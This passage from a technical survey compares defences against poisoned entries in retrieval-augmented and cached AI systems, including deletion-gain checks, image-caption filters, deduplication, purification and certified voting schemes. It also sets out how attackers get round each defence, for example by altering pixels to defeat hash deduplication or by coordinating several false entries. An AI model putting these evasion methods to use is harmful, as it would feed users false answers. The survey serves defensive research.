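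Harmless additions, such as a request for a short answer, can also produce a gain. Deletion gain alone wrongly rejected between 48% and 94% of stored questions with such additions, depending on the conditions. A second test, the answer check, checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It can respond to a word such as "Matterhorn" that appears in both the deleted text and the answer but not in the user's question. The system rejects an entry only when both tests flag it, which reduced false rejections to between 6% and 13%.

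The table compares this defence with others when each is allowed to reject about 5% of legitimate matches. The first kind of poison is a fluent question that steers the model towards a wrong answer. The second adds a wrong answer to the question, and the third is CacheAttack.

| Defence | Fluent steering blocked | Added wrong answer blocked | CacheAttack blocked | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
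| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion gain and answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.021 ms |

A stricter threshold blocks most CacheAttack entries here, which suggests that they only just pass the original one. The fluent attacks are harder to block because their questions are closer to what users ask.

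LaCache does much worse in this comparison than in its own tests. Those tests used poison that included advertising, refusals and malicious instructions, while this comparison uses wrong facts, which can appear in a sentence that otherwise resembles the correct answer. A rival group that also designed the fluent steering attack ran the comparison, using LaCache's slower version. The low block rates are still consistent with the limitation that Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

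Deletion gain and the answer check reduced the success rate of the whole fluent-steering attack from 30.0% to 0.6%. Although 18% of the entries passed, most of these did not contain the attacker's answer or did not match the question. The strongest attack designed against the defence, in which the attacker knew the user's exact question, succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7%. On real prompts, the system rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid matches.

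The defence is fast because it computes the embeddings of the shortened questions in advance, which takes 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. It also needs the full text of the stored request. If an attacker finds an ordinary wording that the model already answers wrongly, the defence has no added text to find. The threat model excludes this case.

### When the request includes a picture

All these tests used text. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) provides evidence from a system that generates images. Such a system starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. To save time, the cache stores half-finished images, and a new request with a similar description continues from one of them. In the design that Sun and colleagues copied from Adobe, a CLIP text similarity above 0.65 counts as a match.

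Their attacker has only an ordinary user's access. The attacker uses response times and similarities between the generated pictures to reconstruct other users' prompts, then submits versions with a logo added. If another user's prompt matches one of these entries, the picture can show the logo although that user never asked for it. The later generation steps follow the new user's prompt, so they may change what the cache supplied, whereas an answer cache returns the poisoned entry unchanged. Adobe's design removes entries that prompts rarely match, so a poisoned entry that matches many requests is likely to stay longer.

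The cache in that system still compares only texts. If users submit a picture with a question, the system has to compare both, and a perfect match on one can outweigh a difference in the other. If it averages the two similarities and uses a threshold of 0.80, two questions about the same picture need a text similarity of only 0.60 to match, so a user who asks whether a mushroom is edible might receive the answer to a question about its colour. Similarly, if two users ask "What is this?", their pictures need a similarity of only 0.60. Requiring each part to pass its own threshold would prevent both mistakes, but fewer requests would match.

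Pictures also make deliberate collisions easier, because an attacker can adjust pixels in tiny steps instead of searching for words. The stored question can then be identical to the user's, with the poison entirely in the picture. There would be no added text for deletion gain to detect, and if the changes are faint and spread over the whole picture, there is no obvious part to delete.

LaCache's check could still work because it compares answers, but the small model would have to process the user's own picture, which would take longer. The check would also probably miss an answer that is wrong about one detail. A separate cache for each user would protect against other users' poison, whatever the key contains.

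## Checking each retrieved item on its own

Separate caches keep one user's poisoned entries away from other users, but they don't help a knowledge base built from public pages, which is useful because other people wrote it. Its operator has to decide which entries to trust. The simplest tests examine one entry at a time, either when someone adds it or when the retriever returns it, and reject it if a score crosses a threshold. Other defences change the question or the search instead of filtering entries.

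### Whether picture and caption match

According to *DSPrompt*, most defences for multimodal retrieval rely on checking whether an entry's picture and text belong together. An encoder such as CLIP provides a score for this:

match(x, t) = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t))

Here x is the picture and t is the caption. The system rejects any entry that scores below a threshold. The operator can set this threshold by scoring pairs known to be clean and choosing a value that rejects a fixed share of them. The score doesn't depend on the question, so the system needs to compute it only once per entry.

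Ha and colleagues tested this idea on their own poisoned pairs, with thresholds that would reject 5% of clean pairs. The filter detected 0% of the poisoned pairs, whereas deleting 5% of all entries at random would remove about 5% of them. The poisoned pairs must therefore have matched better than the weakest clean pairs.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the mean score of poisoned pairs is d standard deviations below that of clean pairs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter catches a share Φ(d − 1.645) of the poisoned pairs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

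| Average match of the poisoned pairs | Share the filter would catch |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations worse than clean pairs | 64% |
| One standard deviation worse | 26% |
| The same | 5% |
| One standard deviation better | 0.4% |

A poisoned image and caption can easily match each other better than an honest pair. In the attack aimed at one question, a language model writes the false caption and an image generator draws a picture of it, so the two agree. Captions on real web pages often give a name or a date and barely describe the picture. An operator could also reject pairs that match suspiciously well, but would lose the most carefully captioned honest entries, and the attacker could respond with a vaguer caption.

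MM-MEPA, the attack that changes only captions, requires a minimum match between caption and picture, and the attacker can set that minimum above any threshold the operator is likely to use. *Hidden in the Metadata* compared the match scores of true and false captions for the same pictures on MultimodalQA. With all four retrievers, the two distributions overlapped heavily and had nearly the same average. The paper's comparison doesn't measure the detection rate at a particular threshold, but under the model above, a filter would catch about the same share of poisoned entries as clean ones.

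The score is also too coarse to catch the kind of false detail these attacks use, because it mainly reflects whether the picture and caption have the same subject. A portrait of a singer matches a caption about her and her earrings whether the caption says studs or hoops, so the one word that matters to the user barely affects the score.

Checking whether an item's picture matches its text is more likely to catch dirty-label poison, which pairs a photograph of one thing with text about another. It should easily catch a flag described as a bird. An eagle described as a buzzard is harder to catch, because both are large brown birds of prey and the encoder may score both descriptions almost equally. Clean-label poison avoids the mismatch by starting from a real photograph of a buzzard. In *DSPrompt*'s tests, such poison still reached the top three for every question on InfoSeek after RoCLIP,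 a method adapted from encoder training, had reranked the entries by how well their pictures and captions matched.

*Hidden in the Metadata* suggests comparing individual regions of a picture with individual claims in its caption. That could expose the false earrings, if the picture shows them clearly. It wouldn't expose an edited photograph, because a caption that mentions the edited detail would match the picture.

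### Traces in the text and the pixels

Some tests ignore the meaning of an entry and look for signs that a program optimised it. For text, the usual signal is perplexity. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each word. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated words with probabilities of 1/10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000, and any reasonable threshold would reject it.

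Because perplexity is an average, a long fluent passage can hide a short string of nonsense. If a model assigns ninety words a probability of 1/20 each and another ten 1/10,000 each, the perplexity of all hundred is only 37. Scoring short stretches of the text separately would expose the nonsense, but most poison for knowledge bases is fluent text written by a language model, and is often more predictable than a human contributor's writing. The entries with the highest perplexity in a product catalogue may well be genuine lists of part numbers.

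A comparable test for pictures is feature squeezing. The system simplifies the picture, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of colours, and measures how far the embedding moves:

shift = 1 − cos(E(x), E(s(x)))

where s(x) is the simplified picture. An ordinary photograph should keep roughly the same embedding. If a picture owes its position to thousands of tiny, coordinated pixel changes, blurring may undo some of them and move the embedding a long way. A large shift is therefore suspicious, but it appears only if the attacker used such changes and didn't prepare them to survive blurring.

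Ha and colleagues also tried a detector that looked for anomalies in text and image together. It caught 3% to 10% of their poisoned entries, about what an operator would catch by discarding a few per cent of all entries at random. One version of their attack uses an ordinary generated picture with no optimised pixels, so this kind of test has nothing to find.

TruFor, a public forgery detector, searches for regions whose fine noise pattern doesn't fit the rest of the picture, as happens when someone pastes an object from one photograph into another. It gives each picture a score and by default treats anything above 0.5 as a forgery. Liang and colleagues, whose attack edits a detail in a relevant photograph, ran it on 180 of their poisoned pictures. The average score was 0.11, and the detector blocked seven of the pictures (3.89%).

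The likely reason is that pasting leaves a boundary between two noise patterns, while an attacker using a modern image-editing model may redraw the entire picture, leaving one consistent pattern. A detector trained on the output of such models might do better, but even a correct detection would not show that the edit makes an answer wrong. Editing is common and mostly harmless, as when sellers remove backgrounds from product photographs or newspapers adjust brightness.

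### Checking the caption against the web

A fact-check compares an entry with evidence from outside the store, so an entry can't pass just because its picture and caption agree. Liang and colleagues tested one on the same 180 pictures. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each, a filter from OpenAI looked for attempts to manipulate the model, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims on the web. Together, these steps blocked 41 of the 180 poisoned pictures (22.78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%).

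The same check did much better against older attacks. On the same questions, it blocked every entry made with PoisonedEye, whose text contains instructions to the model. It also often blocked PoisonedRAG and the attack of Ha and colleagues, which state the false claim openly in the text. This is the strongest result for any single-item check, and it means an operator who uses a capable model to read the text of incoming entries can stop much of the poison from existing attacks.

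The results cover only poisoned entries, so they don't show how many genuine captions the checker would also reject. Without that figure, an operator can't tell whether 22.78% is a modest success or mostly the result of a checker that rejects many captions, genuine or not.

Edited photographs passed because the captions, written as concise summaries for retrieval, usually left out the edited detail. An operator could have the model answer the user's question from the picture and then check that answer against the web. This would expose the false detail, but the system would have to search for every question instead of once per entry. The web also may not contain the fact in words, as with the hummingbird's beak.

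A false claim about a private matter is just as hard to check. For example, a company's store may hold photographs of its own machines with captions about their settings, and no public source can confirm or refute the captions.

### Rewording the question

An operator can also change the query and leave the entries alone. In query paraphrasing, which needs no threshold, a language model rewords the user's question before the search. If an attacker has fitted the poison to one exact wording, a different wording might no longer retrieve it.

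Liu and colleagues tested paraphrasing, duplicate removal, changes to the retrieval structure and image purification, and concluded that all four had limited effect and involved trade-offs. In their system, the query also contains the user's picture, which paraphrasing doesn't change. Dirty-label poison that copies the picture therefore still matches it perfectly, and clean-label poison keeps the match created by its pixel changes.

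Text-only search is a fairer test of paraphrasing, and *Hidden in the Metadata* reports such a test for its false captions. The table shows the results averaged over four retrievers, and the last two rows are also averaged over two generators.

| Average | MultimodalQA, original | MultimodalQA, reworded | WebQA, original | WebQA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison retrieved | 52.2% | 52.2% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
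| Attack success | 54.1% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 47.4% |
| Correct answers under attack | 27.4% | 25.6% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The retriever returned the poison just as often as before, so the small fall in attack success must have come from the generator. Correct answers also became slightly rarer. Some of the fall in attack success may be an artefact of scoring answers by their exact wording.

The geometry of embeddings explains why retrieval hardly changed. Suppose the reworded question q′ has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original question q. Then

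q′ = 0.95 q + 0.31 r

where r is a direction at right angles to q. An entry's new score is 0.95 times its old one plus 0.31 times its similarity to r. If r reflects nothing but the choice of words, that second part is small for most entries, so all the scores shrink by about the same factor and their order stays the same. A poisoned entry at 0.90 falls to about 0.86 and an honest one at 0.80 falls to 0.76. The order changes only if the two scores were already close or if r happens to favour the honest entry.

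Rewording that moves the query further would affect the poison more, but it would also change what the user asked. An attacker who expects rewording can also generate a few dozen versions of the question in advance and fit the poison to their average embedding, as with a hub aimed at one subject.

### Removing duplicates and removing noise

Duplicate removal works against attackers who insert the same picture several times. The system computes a cryptographic hash of each picture, such as SHA-256, and keeps only one entry per hash. This filter cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks on InfoSeek from 98% to 54% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

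An attacker could change a different pixel in each of the five copies. The embeddings would hardly change, but each copy would have its own hash, so the filter would keep them all. Success should then return to nearly 98%, so the 54% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Clean-label poison can get past the filter without this step, because no two files are identical if the attacker starts from different photographs of buzzards or begins each optimisation with different random noise.

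The filter also needs a rule for which copy to keep. Many genuine entries share a picture, such as a press photograph of two people that appears in both of their encyclopedia articles. If an attacker copies a picture already in the store, deleting the wrong entry removes the genuine text and leaves the false text. Keeping the older entry would usually be safer, but that requires reliable records of when each entry arrived.

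Purification instead tries to clean the picture. A common method adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's small pixel changes. The retriever then uses the embedding of the cleaned picture.

In the earlier clean-label example, pixel changes raised the buzzard entry's score from 1.80 to 1.95, while the best unpoisoned entry scored 1.90. Purification that removes the whole gain stops the attack, but if it removes only 0.04, the poisoned entry still ranks first with 1.91.

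Removing the pixel changes completely doesn't guarantee success either, because the similarity between the animals and the wording of the text can be enough for the attack to work. For example, a poisoned text that repeats the question closely might have a text similarity of 0.75 instead of 0.60, and the unaltered buzzard photograph would then score 1.95.

Purification has no noise to remove from dirty-label poison, because the copied picture is genuine. Its cleaned version will still match the user's picture about as well as any other cleaned photograph of the same scene could. Exact-duplicate removal stops identical copies but misses optimised pictures, which purification weakens. An attacker facing both defences would have to make five slightly different copies, which takes almost no effort.

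Purification also takes time and reduces accuracy. At one second per picture, cleaning the 481,782 pictures in the InfoSeek store would take a single processor more than five days. The operator could clean only the pictures the retriever returns, but by then the poison may already have pushed legitimate entries out of the top-k. Cleaning can also blur details that a user might ask about, such as the markings on a wing, and make correct pictures harder to find, as JPEG compression and blurring did in the tests on universal hubs.

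### Changing what the system compares and reads

Changing the retrieval structure means changing which parts of the query and the entry count towards the score, or how the system combines them. With score fusion, a copied image can compensate for text that matches the query poorly. If the system instead ranked entries by the lower of their image and text similarities, a dirty-label entry with similarities of 1 and 0.45 would score 0.45 and rank below a clean entry with 0.80 and 0.60, which would score 0.60.

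The attacker can respond by improving the weaker part. The false passage in a dirty-label entry usually includes the question itself, which can raise its text similarity well above 0.60. A stricter rule therefore removes poison whose text is only loosely related to the question but leaves poison that matches in both image and text. It also penalises legitimate entries, since an encyclopedia article about golden eagles may not resemble the question "Which bird is this?"

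Searching by text alone would stop the copied picture from affecting the ranking, but the retriever could no longer use the user's photograph to identify the bird. Searching by picture alone would make use of the photograph but give the copied picture a perfect score. Each change moves the weak point to a different part of the entry and makes retrieval less accurate or, if the system runs several searches, slower.

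Another simple change is to give the generator more entries. In 180 cases where their edited photograph ranked first, Liang and colleagues compared the generator's answers when it received only that photograph with its answers when it received the top three. All six models gave the attacker's answer less often with three, but the average rate fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%. The drops ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

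That test probably underestimates the benefit, because most of the everyday photographs in the store were unrelated to the question and couldn't contradict the poison. Two genuine photographs of the same pub would give the generator evidence against the edited one, though it might still follow the top-ranked picture rather than the majority.

### When everything in the item agrees

A careful attacker can produce an item whose fluent text and natural-looking picture match each other and the question. Image-caption filters, perplexity tests and forgery detectors all look for defects that such an item doesn't have. They are still worth running where they add little overhead, because they catch gibberish, visible noise, embedded instructions and text attached to the wrong picture. But a store in which they find none of these may still be poisoned.

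Stricter thresholds don't solve this, because a false item can look exactly like a true item containing new information. If the owner of a pub repaints its red downspouts black, the next genuine photograph will contradict every older source, just as a poisoned one would. A filter that rejected both would keep the store out of date. The system needs evidence beyond the item itself to tell them apart.

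IRAG, a defence presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, partly checks each retrieved item on its own. According to *DSPrompt*, it combines tests on the image, explicit matching of image and text, and "hazard separation" over several references. Liang and colleagues describe the last step as isolating the retrieved entries from one another, which reduces the influence of a poisoned text. They cite IRAG to illustrate why false text is easier to counter than a false picture, but it wasn't among the defences they tested against their own attack.

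The separation depends on having several redundant references for each question, which *DSPrompt* names as its main weakness. WebQA questions can have more than one valid image-caption pair, but each question in the MultimodalQA subset that *Hidden in the Metadata* used has exactly one. If the retriever returns that pair and a poisoned one, the system has only one genuine reference to compare with the false one. An attacker may also create redundancy by filling every retrieval slot with false references that support one another.

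## Letting the retrieved items vote

A system can also compare the retrieved items with one another. If most of them are genuine and support the same answer, the system can adopt that answer without identifying the false ones. This works even when a well-made false item looks just like a genuine one, but it requires several genuine items for each question.

### What a majority of neighbours can guarantee

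Researchers first worked out the mathematics for classifiers. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k stored examples closest to a new input and adopts their most common label. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved how many poisoned examples such a vote can withstand. This kind of proof, called a certificate, covers every possible attack up to a stated number of poisoned items, including attacks by someone who knows the defence.

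Suppose k is 9, and seven neighbours have the right label and two have the same wrong one. An inserted example that gets into the nearest nine pushes another out. In the worst case, the system loses a vote for the right label and gains one for the wrong label, so each insertion reduces the lead by two. Two insertions leave the right label ahead by 5 to 4, but three give the wrong label a majority of 5 to 4. In general, the result is safe against

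⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1 poisoned examples

where s_a is the number of votes for the winning label, s_b is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding up. The term t is 1 if a tie would go to the winning label and 0 otherwise. With 7 votes against 2, the formula gives 2 either way.

The formula also covers attackers who can alter or delete examples. An attacker who can only insert them has less power, because each insertion pushes out the most distant of the nine neighbours. If the two wrong votes come from the eighth and ninth neighbours, the first two insertions only replace them with other wrong votes, so the attacker needs five insertions to win.

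The formula doesn't depend on the size of the store. The five pairs that Liu and colleagues inserted per question were only about 0.001% of the InfoSeek store. But even a unanimous vote of nine clean neighbours withstands only four insertions, so those five pairs could win by 5 to 4. Thousands of poisoned entries on other subjects would take no votes from the right answer. A universal hub gets only one vote per question, however many questions retrieve it, so voting should work much better against a hub than against several entries aimed at the same question.

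To withstand e insertions, a vote needs at least 2e + 1 neighbours. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in their tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier is guaranteed to get right whatever the attacker does. With 500 poisoned examples in CIFAR10, using CLIP embeddings raised certified accuracy by 43.0%, presumably because they place more examples of the right class near each image, which increases that class's lead in the vote. This result assumes that CLIP itself has not been poisoned. Using fewer neighbours gave better accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

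The certificate also assumes that k is fixed. Many systems choose k by testing which value works best on the stored data. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that poison far from the query can influence this choice. If the poison changes k from 3 to 5, the label may change even though none of the three nearest neighbours is poisoned. An operator can prevent this by fixing k in advance or choosing it on trusted data.

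None of this covers feature caches such as Tip-Adapter's, whose votes have unequal weights.

### Voting on written answers

Labels are easy to count, but free-form answers are harder because a language model may write "Mount Everest" from one passage and "Everest is the highest" from another. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with RobustRAG, the first defence with a certificate for free-form answers. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage each, and has the model answer the question from each group separately, so a poisoned passage can affect only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers in one of two ways.

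In the keyword version, the system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

The other version combines the answers as the model writes them. For each group, the model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across groups. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the system writes it. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. A poisoned group can add at most 1 to a token's total, so it can't overturn a large lead.

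To see how the certificate for the keyword version works, suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, one of them poisoned, and each yields an answer. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword must then appear in at least two answers.

- "Everest" appears in eight honest answers, so it always stays.
- "Fuji" appears only in the poisoned answer, so the system always discards it.
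- "Nepal" appears in one honest answer, so the attacker can get it kept by repeating it.

To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of borderline words like "Nepal" and have the model answer from each. The certificate holds only if every answer is right. If two poisoned passages both named Fuji, that word would also reach the threshold. The operator could raise the threshold, but the system would then discard more correct keywords.

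Xiang and colleagues' method depends on useful, benign passages outnumbering malicious ones. Irrelevant passages don't help, because the model outputs "I don't know" for them and the system discards those answers. When five of ten passages were malicious, certified accuracy fell to zero.

Their main tests allow one malicious passage in ten, which they justify by arguing that it is hard to get several malicious pages into the top web search results. This assumption is less safe for a knowledge base that anyone can add to, and some of the multimodal attacks inserted five entries per question. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The multiple-choice test uses a plain majority vote and the others use keywords.

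| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one malicious passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantee is much weaker for written answers than for multiple choice, but it is only a lower limit on accuracy. Under two known attacks, the system still answered 64% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, the same as without an attack. With one malicious passage, the worst-case accuracy on these questions is therefore between 34% and 64%.

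### What the vote costs

Xiang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on short questions when nobody was attacking. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) later found larger losses in *ReliabilityRAG*. Across three models, the keyword version scored 6 to 10 percentage points below an undefended system on Natural Questions and 14 to 20 points below it on biographies. Three of these researchers had also worked on RobustRAG, so they probably did not set out to make it look bad. Reducing an answer to keywords discards how the facts relate to one another, which matters more in a biography than in a one-word answer.

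Answering from each passage separately also takes longer. In the original tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call processes only one short passage. However, *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) notes that the number of calls grows with the number of retrieved documents, which makes real-time use computationally demanding.

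Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer but weaken the guarantee. With three passages per group, the extra evidence eliminated one version's loss of 7 percentage points on RealtimeQA. But ten passages then make only four groups, so a single poisoned passage affects a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth.

### Looking for contradictions

Shen and colleagues propose a defence, ReliabilityRAG, that doesn't use keywords. The model again answers from each document separately, but the system uses these answers only to decide which documents to trust. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. The main model then reads those documents in full and writes the final answer.

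Suppose the system retrieves five documents, two of them poisoned. If documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5, the two sets tie at three members each. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3 because it favours higher-ranked documents. For up to 20 documents, it can check every possible set, at most about a million, in milliseconds.

The table compares the defences on GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contains a malicious instruction. Natural Questions results are percentages of correct answers, and biographies are scored out of 100.

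| Test | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Natural Questions, poison ranked first | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Natural Questions, poison ranked tenth | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, poison ranked first | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, poison ranked tenth | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

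ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the undefended system's accuracy and did better under attack than RobustRAG, most clearly on biographies.

Its guarantee is harder to apply. If the smaller model never made a mistake, the system would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. With mistakes, the proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents, and the chance of selecting a poisoned one becomes very small only when there are many documents. The proof also assumes that the smaller model rarely marks two honest answers as contradictory. With eight honest documents and two poisoned ones, this must happen for fewer than one pair in sixteen, and the limit becomes stricter as the number of documents grows. The model in the experiments gets about 9% of pairs wrong on a standard test, but not all of those errors are false contradictions, so it is unclear whether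 the model meets the limit.

Using rank also suits web search better than a store of embeddings. A search engine's ranking partly reflects a page's reputation, which is hard to fake. In a knowledge base searched by similarity, rank measures only how close an entry is to the query, which is what attackers optimise. A poisoned entry will therefore often rank first, and a rule that favours high ranks will help the attacker.

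The version for larger collections depends even more on rank. It draws 20 samples of two documents from the top 50, choosing each document with a probability that falls by 10% per rank, and checks the answers from different samples for contradictions. If an attacker controls five of the 50 documents, about 65% of samples will contain poison when those five rank highest, but fewer than 1% will when they rank lowest. Shen and colleagues report that this version still performs reasonably well with 40% of the documents poisoned, but in that test they poisoned the lowest ranks and made sure that every document was relevant.

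*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent variant, takes the vote in embedding space. It forms every subset of a given size, such as three of eight retrieved passages, and chooses the subset whose embedding lies closest to more than half of the others. The language model receives a weighted average of that subset's embeddings. Because the model answers only once, a question took about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG in the same tests. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% against RobustRAG, although RobustRAG gave slightly more correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, RobustRAG was correct 56% of the time under attack and PRA-RAG 37%.

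The newer method's guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. One poisoned passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee holds for at most one. It limits how far the combined embedding can move, but doesn't ensure that the answer stays correct. Under attack, the average limits ranged from 48 to 134 degrees. Unrelated embeddings are typically about 90 degrees apart, so some of these limits rule out very little.

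### When only one picture is relevant

All these tests of written answers used text, but the counting argument would also apply to pictures. If a question has a short list of possible answers, a system could show the vision-language model one retrieved picture at a time and count the answers. Because each vote answers the user's question, voting could also expose a false detail that a general caption omits. For example, if one edited photograph shows a pub with black downspouts and three genuine ones show red, red wins 3 to 1.

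The difficulty is finding the three genuine photographs. A system needs at least two relevant, genuine pictures that lead to the right answer to outvote one poisoned picture. To outvote five, it needs six, so it must retrieve at least 11 pictures. Where a question has only one correct entry, as in the MultimodalQA subset used to test false captions, voting can at best produce a tie against a single poisoned entry. Retrieving more pictures doesn't help if the store has no other picture of the pub.

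RobustRAG's keyword filter would have the same problem. Its threshold falls when few passages produce an answer, so that the system doesn't discard everything. With the default settings for short answers, the filter keeps a word that appears in only one answer unless at least six passages produce answers. If only one genuine and one poisoned picture are relevant, the filter keeps the keywords from both, and the model has to choose between them.

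In the three-image test by Liang and colleagues, the generator read all three pictures together and wrote a single answer, which lowered the attack's success only from 70.6% to 63.1%. A vote would have used a separate answer for each picture, so a poisoned picture could have changed only one of the three. Joint reading sets no such limit, because the model may base its whole answer on the picture that seems most relevant, which in this test was usually the poisoned one.

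A vote would probably have done worse than joint reading. The other two pictures were mostly unrelated to the question, and if the model had answered "I don't know" from them, the poisoned picture would have won with the only vote and the success rate would have been about 70.6% again. The extra pictures must have helped joint reading slightly in some way other than outvoting the poisoned one, perhaps by distracting the model from the false detail.

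Voting may also fail on questions that compare several pictures. If a user asks which of two churches has the taller spire, neither photograph answers the question alone, so a system that examines them separately may get no votes. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. Each simpler question would then need its own majority of votes from unpoisoned items. Liang and colleagues excluded questions that require several pictures, so their results don't show how well their attack works on them.

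Voting is more promising for stores with many similar entries, such as collections of labelled tissue images. A new image has many clean neighbours there, and the answer is a label from a short list. The M3Att attack on medical stores spreads 40 poisoned images over as many clusters, so a query may often retrieve only one or two of them among many clean images. The clean images could then outvote the poisoned ones if most of their labels agree. An attacker who expected a vote could concentrate the 40 images on fewer clusters, but would then affect fewer patients. Nobody seems to have tested this.

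### Certificates for images

No one appears to have published a test of a certified defence on multimodal retrieval. IRAG, which isolates the retrieved entries from one another, is the closest in method. The closest certificates are for image classification. These come from Jia and colleagues and from *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024), which is designed for classifiers with only a few labelled pictures per class.

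For each class, FCert measures the distance from a new picture to every labelled picture in that class, discards equal numbers of the smallest and largest distances, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average. Discarding the extremes prevents a single poisoned picture extremely close to the new one from deciding the result, which can happen in a cache with weighted votes.

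For example, suppose the five pictures in the right class are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the system discards the smallest and largest distances and averages the rest. The average is 3. An attacker who replaces one picture can raise it to at most 4, by removing the closest picture and adding a very distant one. If the distances in another class are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, replacing one picture there can reduce its average from 8 to 7. Since 4 is still less than 7, the right class wins whatever the attacker does with one picture in each class.

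The method can withstand poison in fewer than half of a class's pictures, for example up to two out of five. Wang and colleagues tested it with CLIP and DINOv2 on three image collections, including one of bird species. Without an attack, it was as accurate as the best existing methods.

This could suit a feature cache whose labelled pictures come from outside sources. It doesn't apply directly to a knowledge base, because the proof assumes a fixed number of pictures for each class, and a question about one pub may have no such set.

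## Filtering retrieved items by how they cluster

Voting requires the model to answer from each retrieved item separately. A system can avoid most of that work by comparing the items' embeddings and removing suspicious items before the model answers. An outlier filter assumes that genuine items are in the majority and resemble one another, so it removes items that differ from the rest. A coordination filter instead assumes that an attacker may have inserted several versions of the same false claim, so it removes groups of items that are too similar.

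Which filter works depends on how many poisoned items the retriever returns. Take these cosine similarities between pairs of items:

| | Genuine | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Poisoned | 0.60 | 0.95 |

If the retriever returns four genuine items and one poisoned one, each genuine item has an average similarity of 0.75 to the other four items, and the poisoned item has an average of 0.60. An outlier filter removes the poisoned item. A coordination filter removes the four genuine items, because they form the only close group, and leaves the model with just the poisoned item.

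If three of the five items are poisoned, the averages are 0.78 for poisoned items and 0.65 for genuine ones. The outlier filter then removes genuine items, and the coordination filter removes poisoned ones. With two poisoned items, the averages are 0.69 and 0.70, so an outlier filter can hardly distinguish poisoned items from genuine ones. The operator doesn't know which case applies to a given question.

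### Removing the document that differs

An ordinary text embedding mostly reflects the topic, so a false document about Mount Everest lies close to a true one. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to isolate each document's effect on the answer. They run a separate encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each document, and record how the document shifts the encoder's internal state. They keep only the coordinates that respond strongly, shorten unusually large shifts, and subtract the average:

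zᵢ = δᵢ − (1/k) Σ δⱼ

Here δᵢ is the shift caused by document i, and k is the number of documents. The subtraction removes what the documents have in common, which is mainly the topic.

The system then finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of extreme values can't move this point far. Each document's score combines its angle to the median with its angles to its nearest neighbours. The system keeps the documents with the lowest scores, at most half of those retrieved (rounded up).

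The main tests used ten retrieved documents, one of them poisoned. The table averages the results over three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of 100 questions. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, clusters the retrieved documents and compares them with the model's own knowledge.

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct under PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG success |
|---|---|---|---|
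| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

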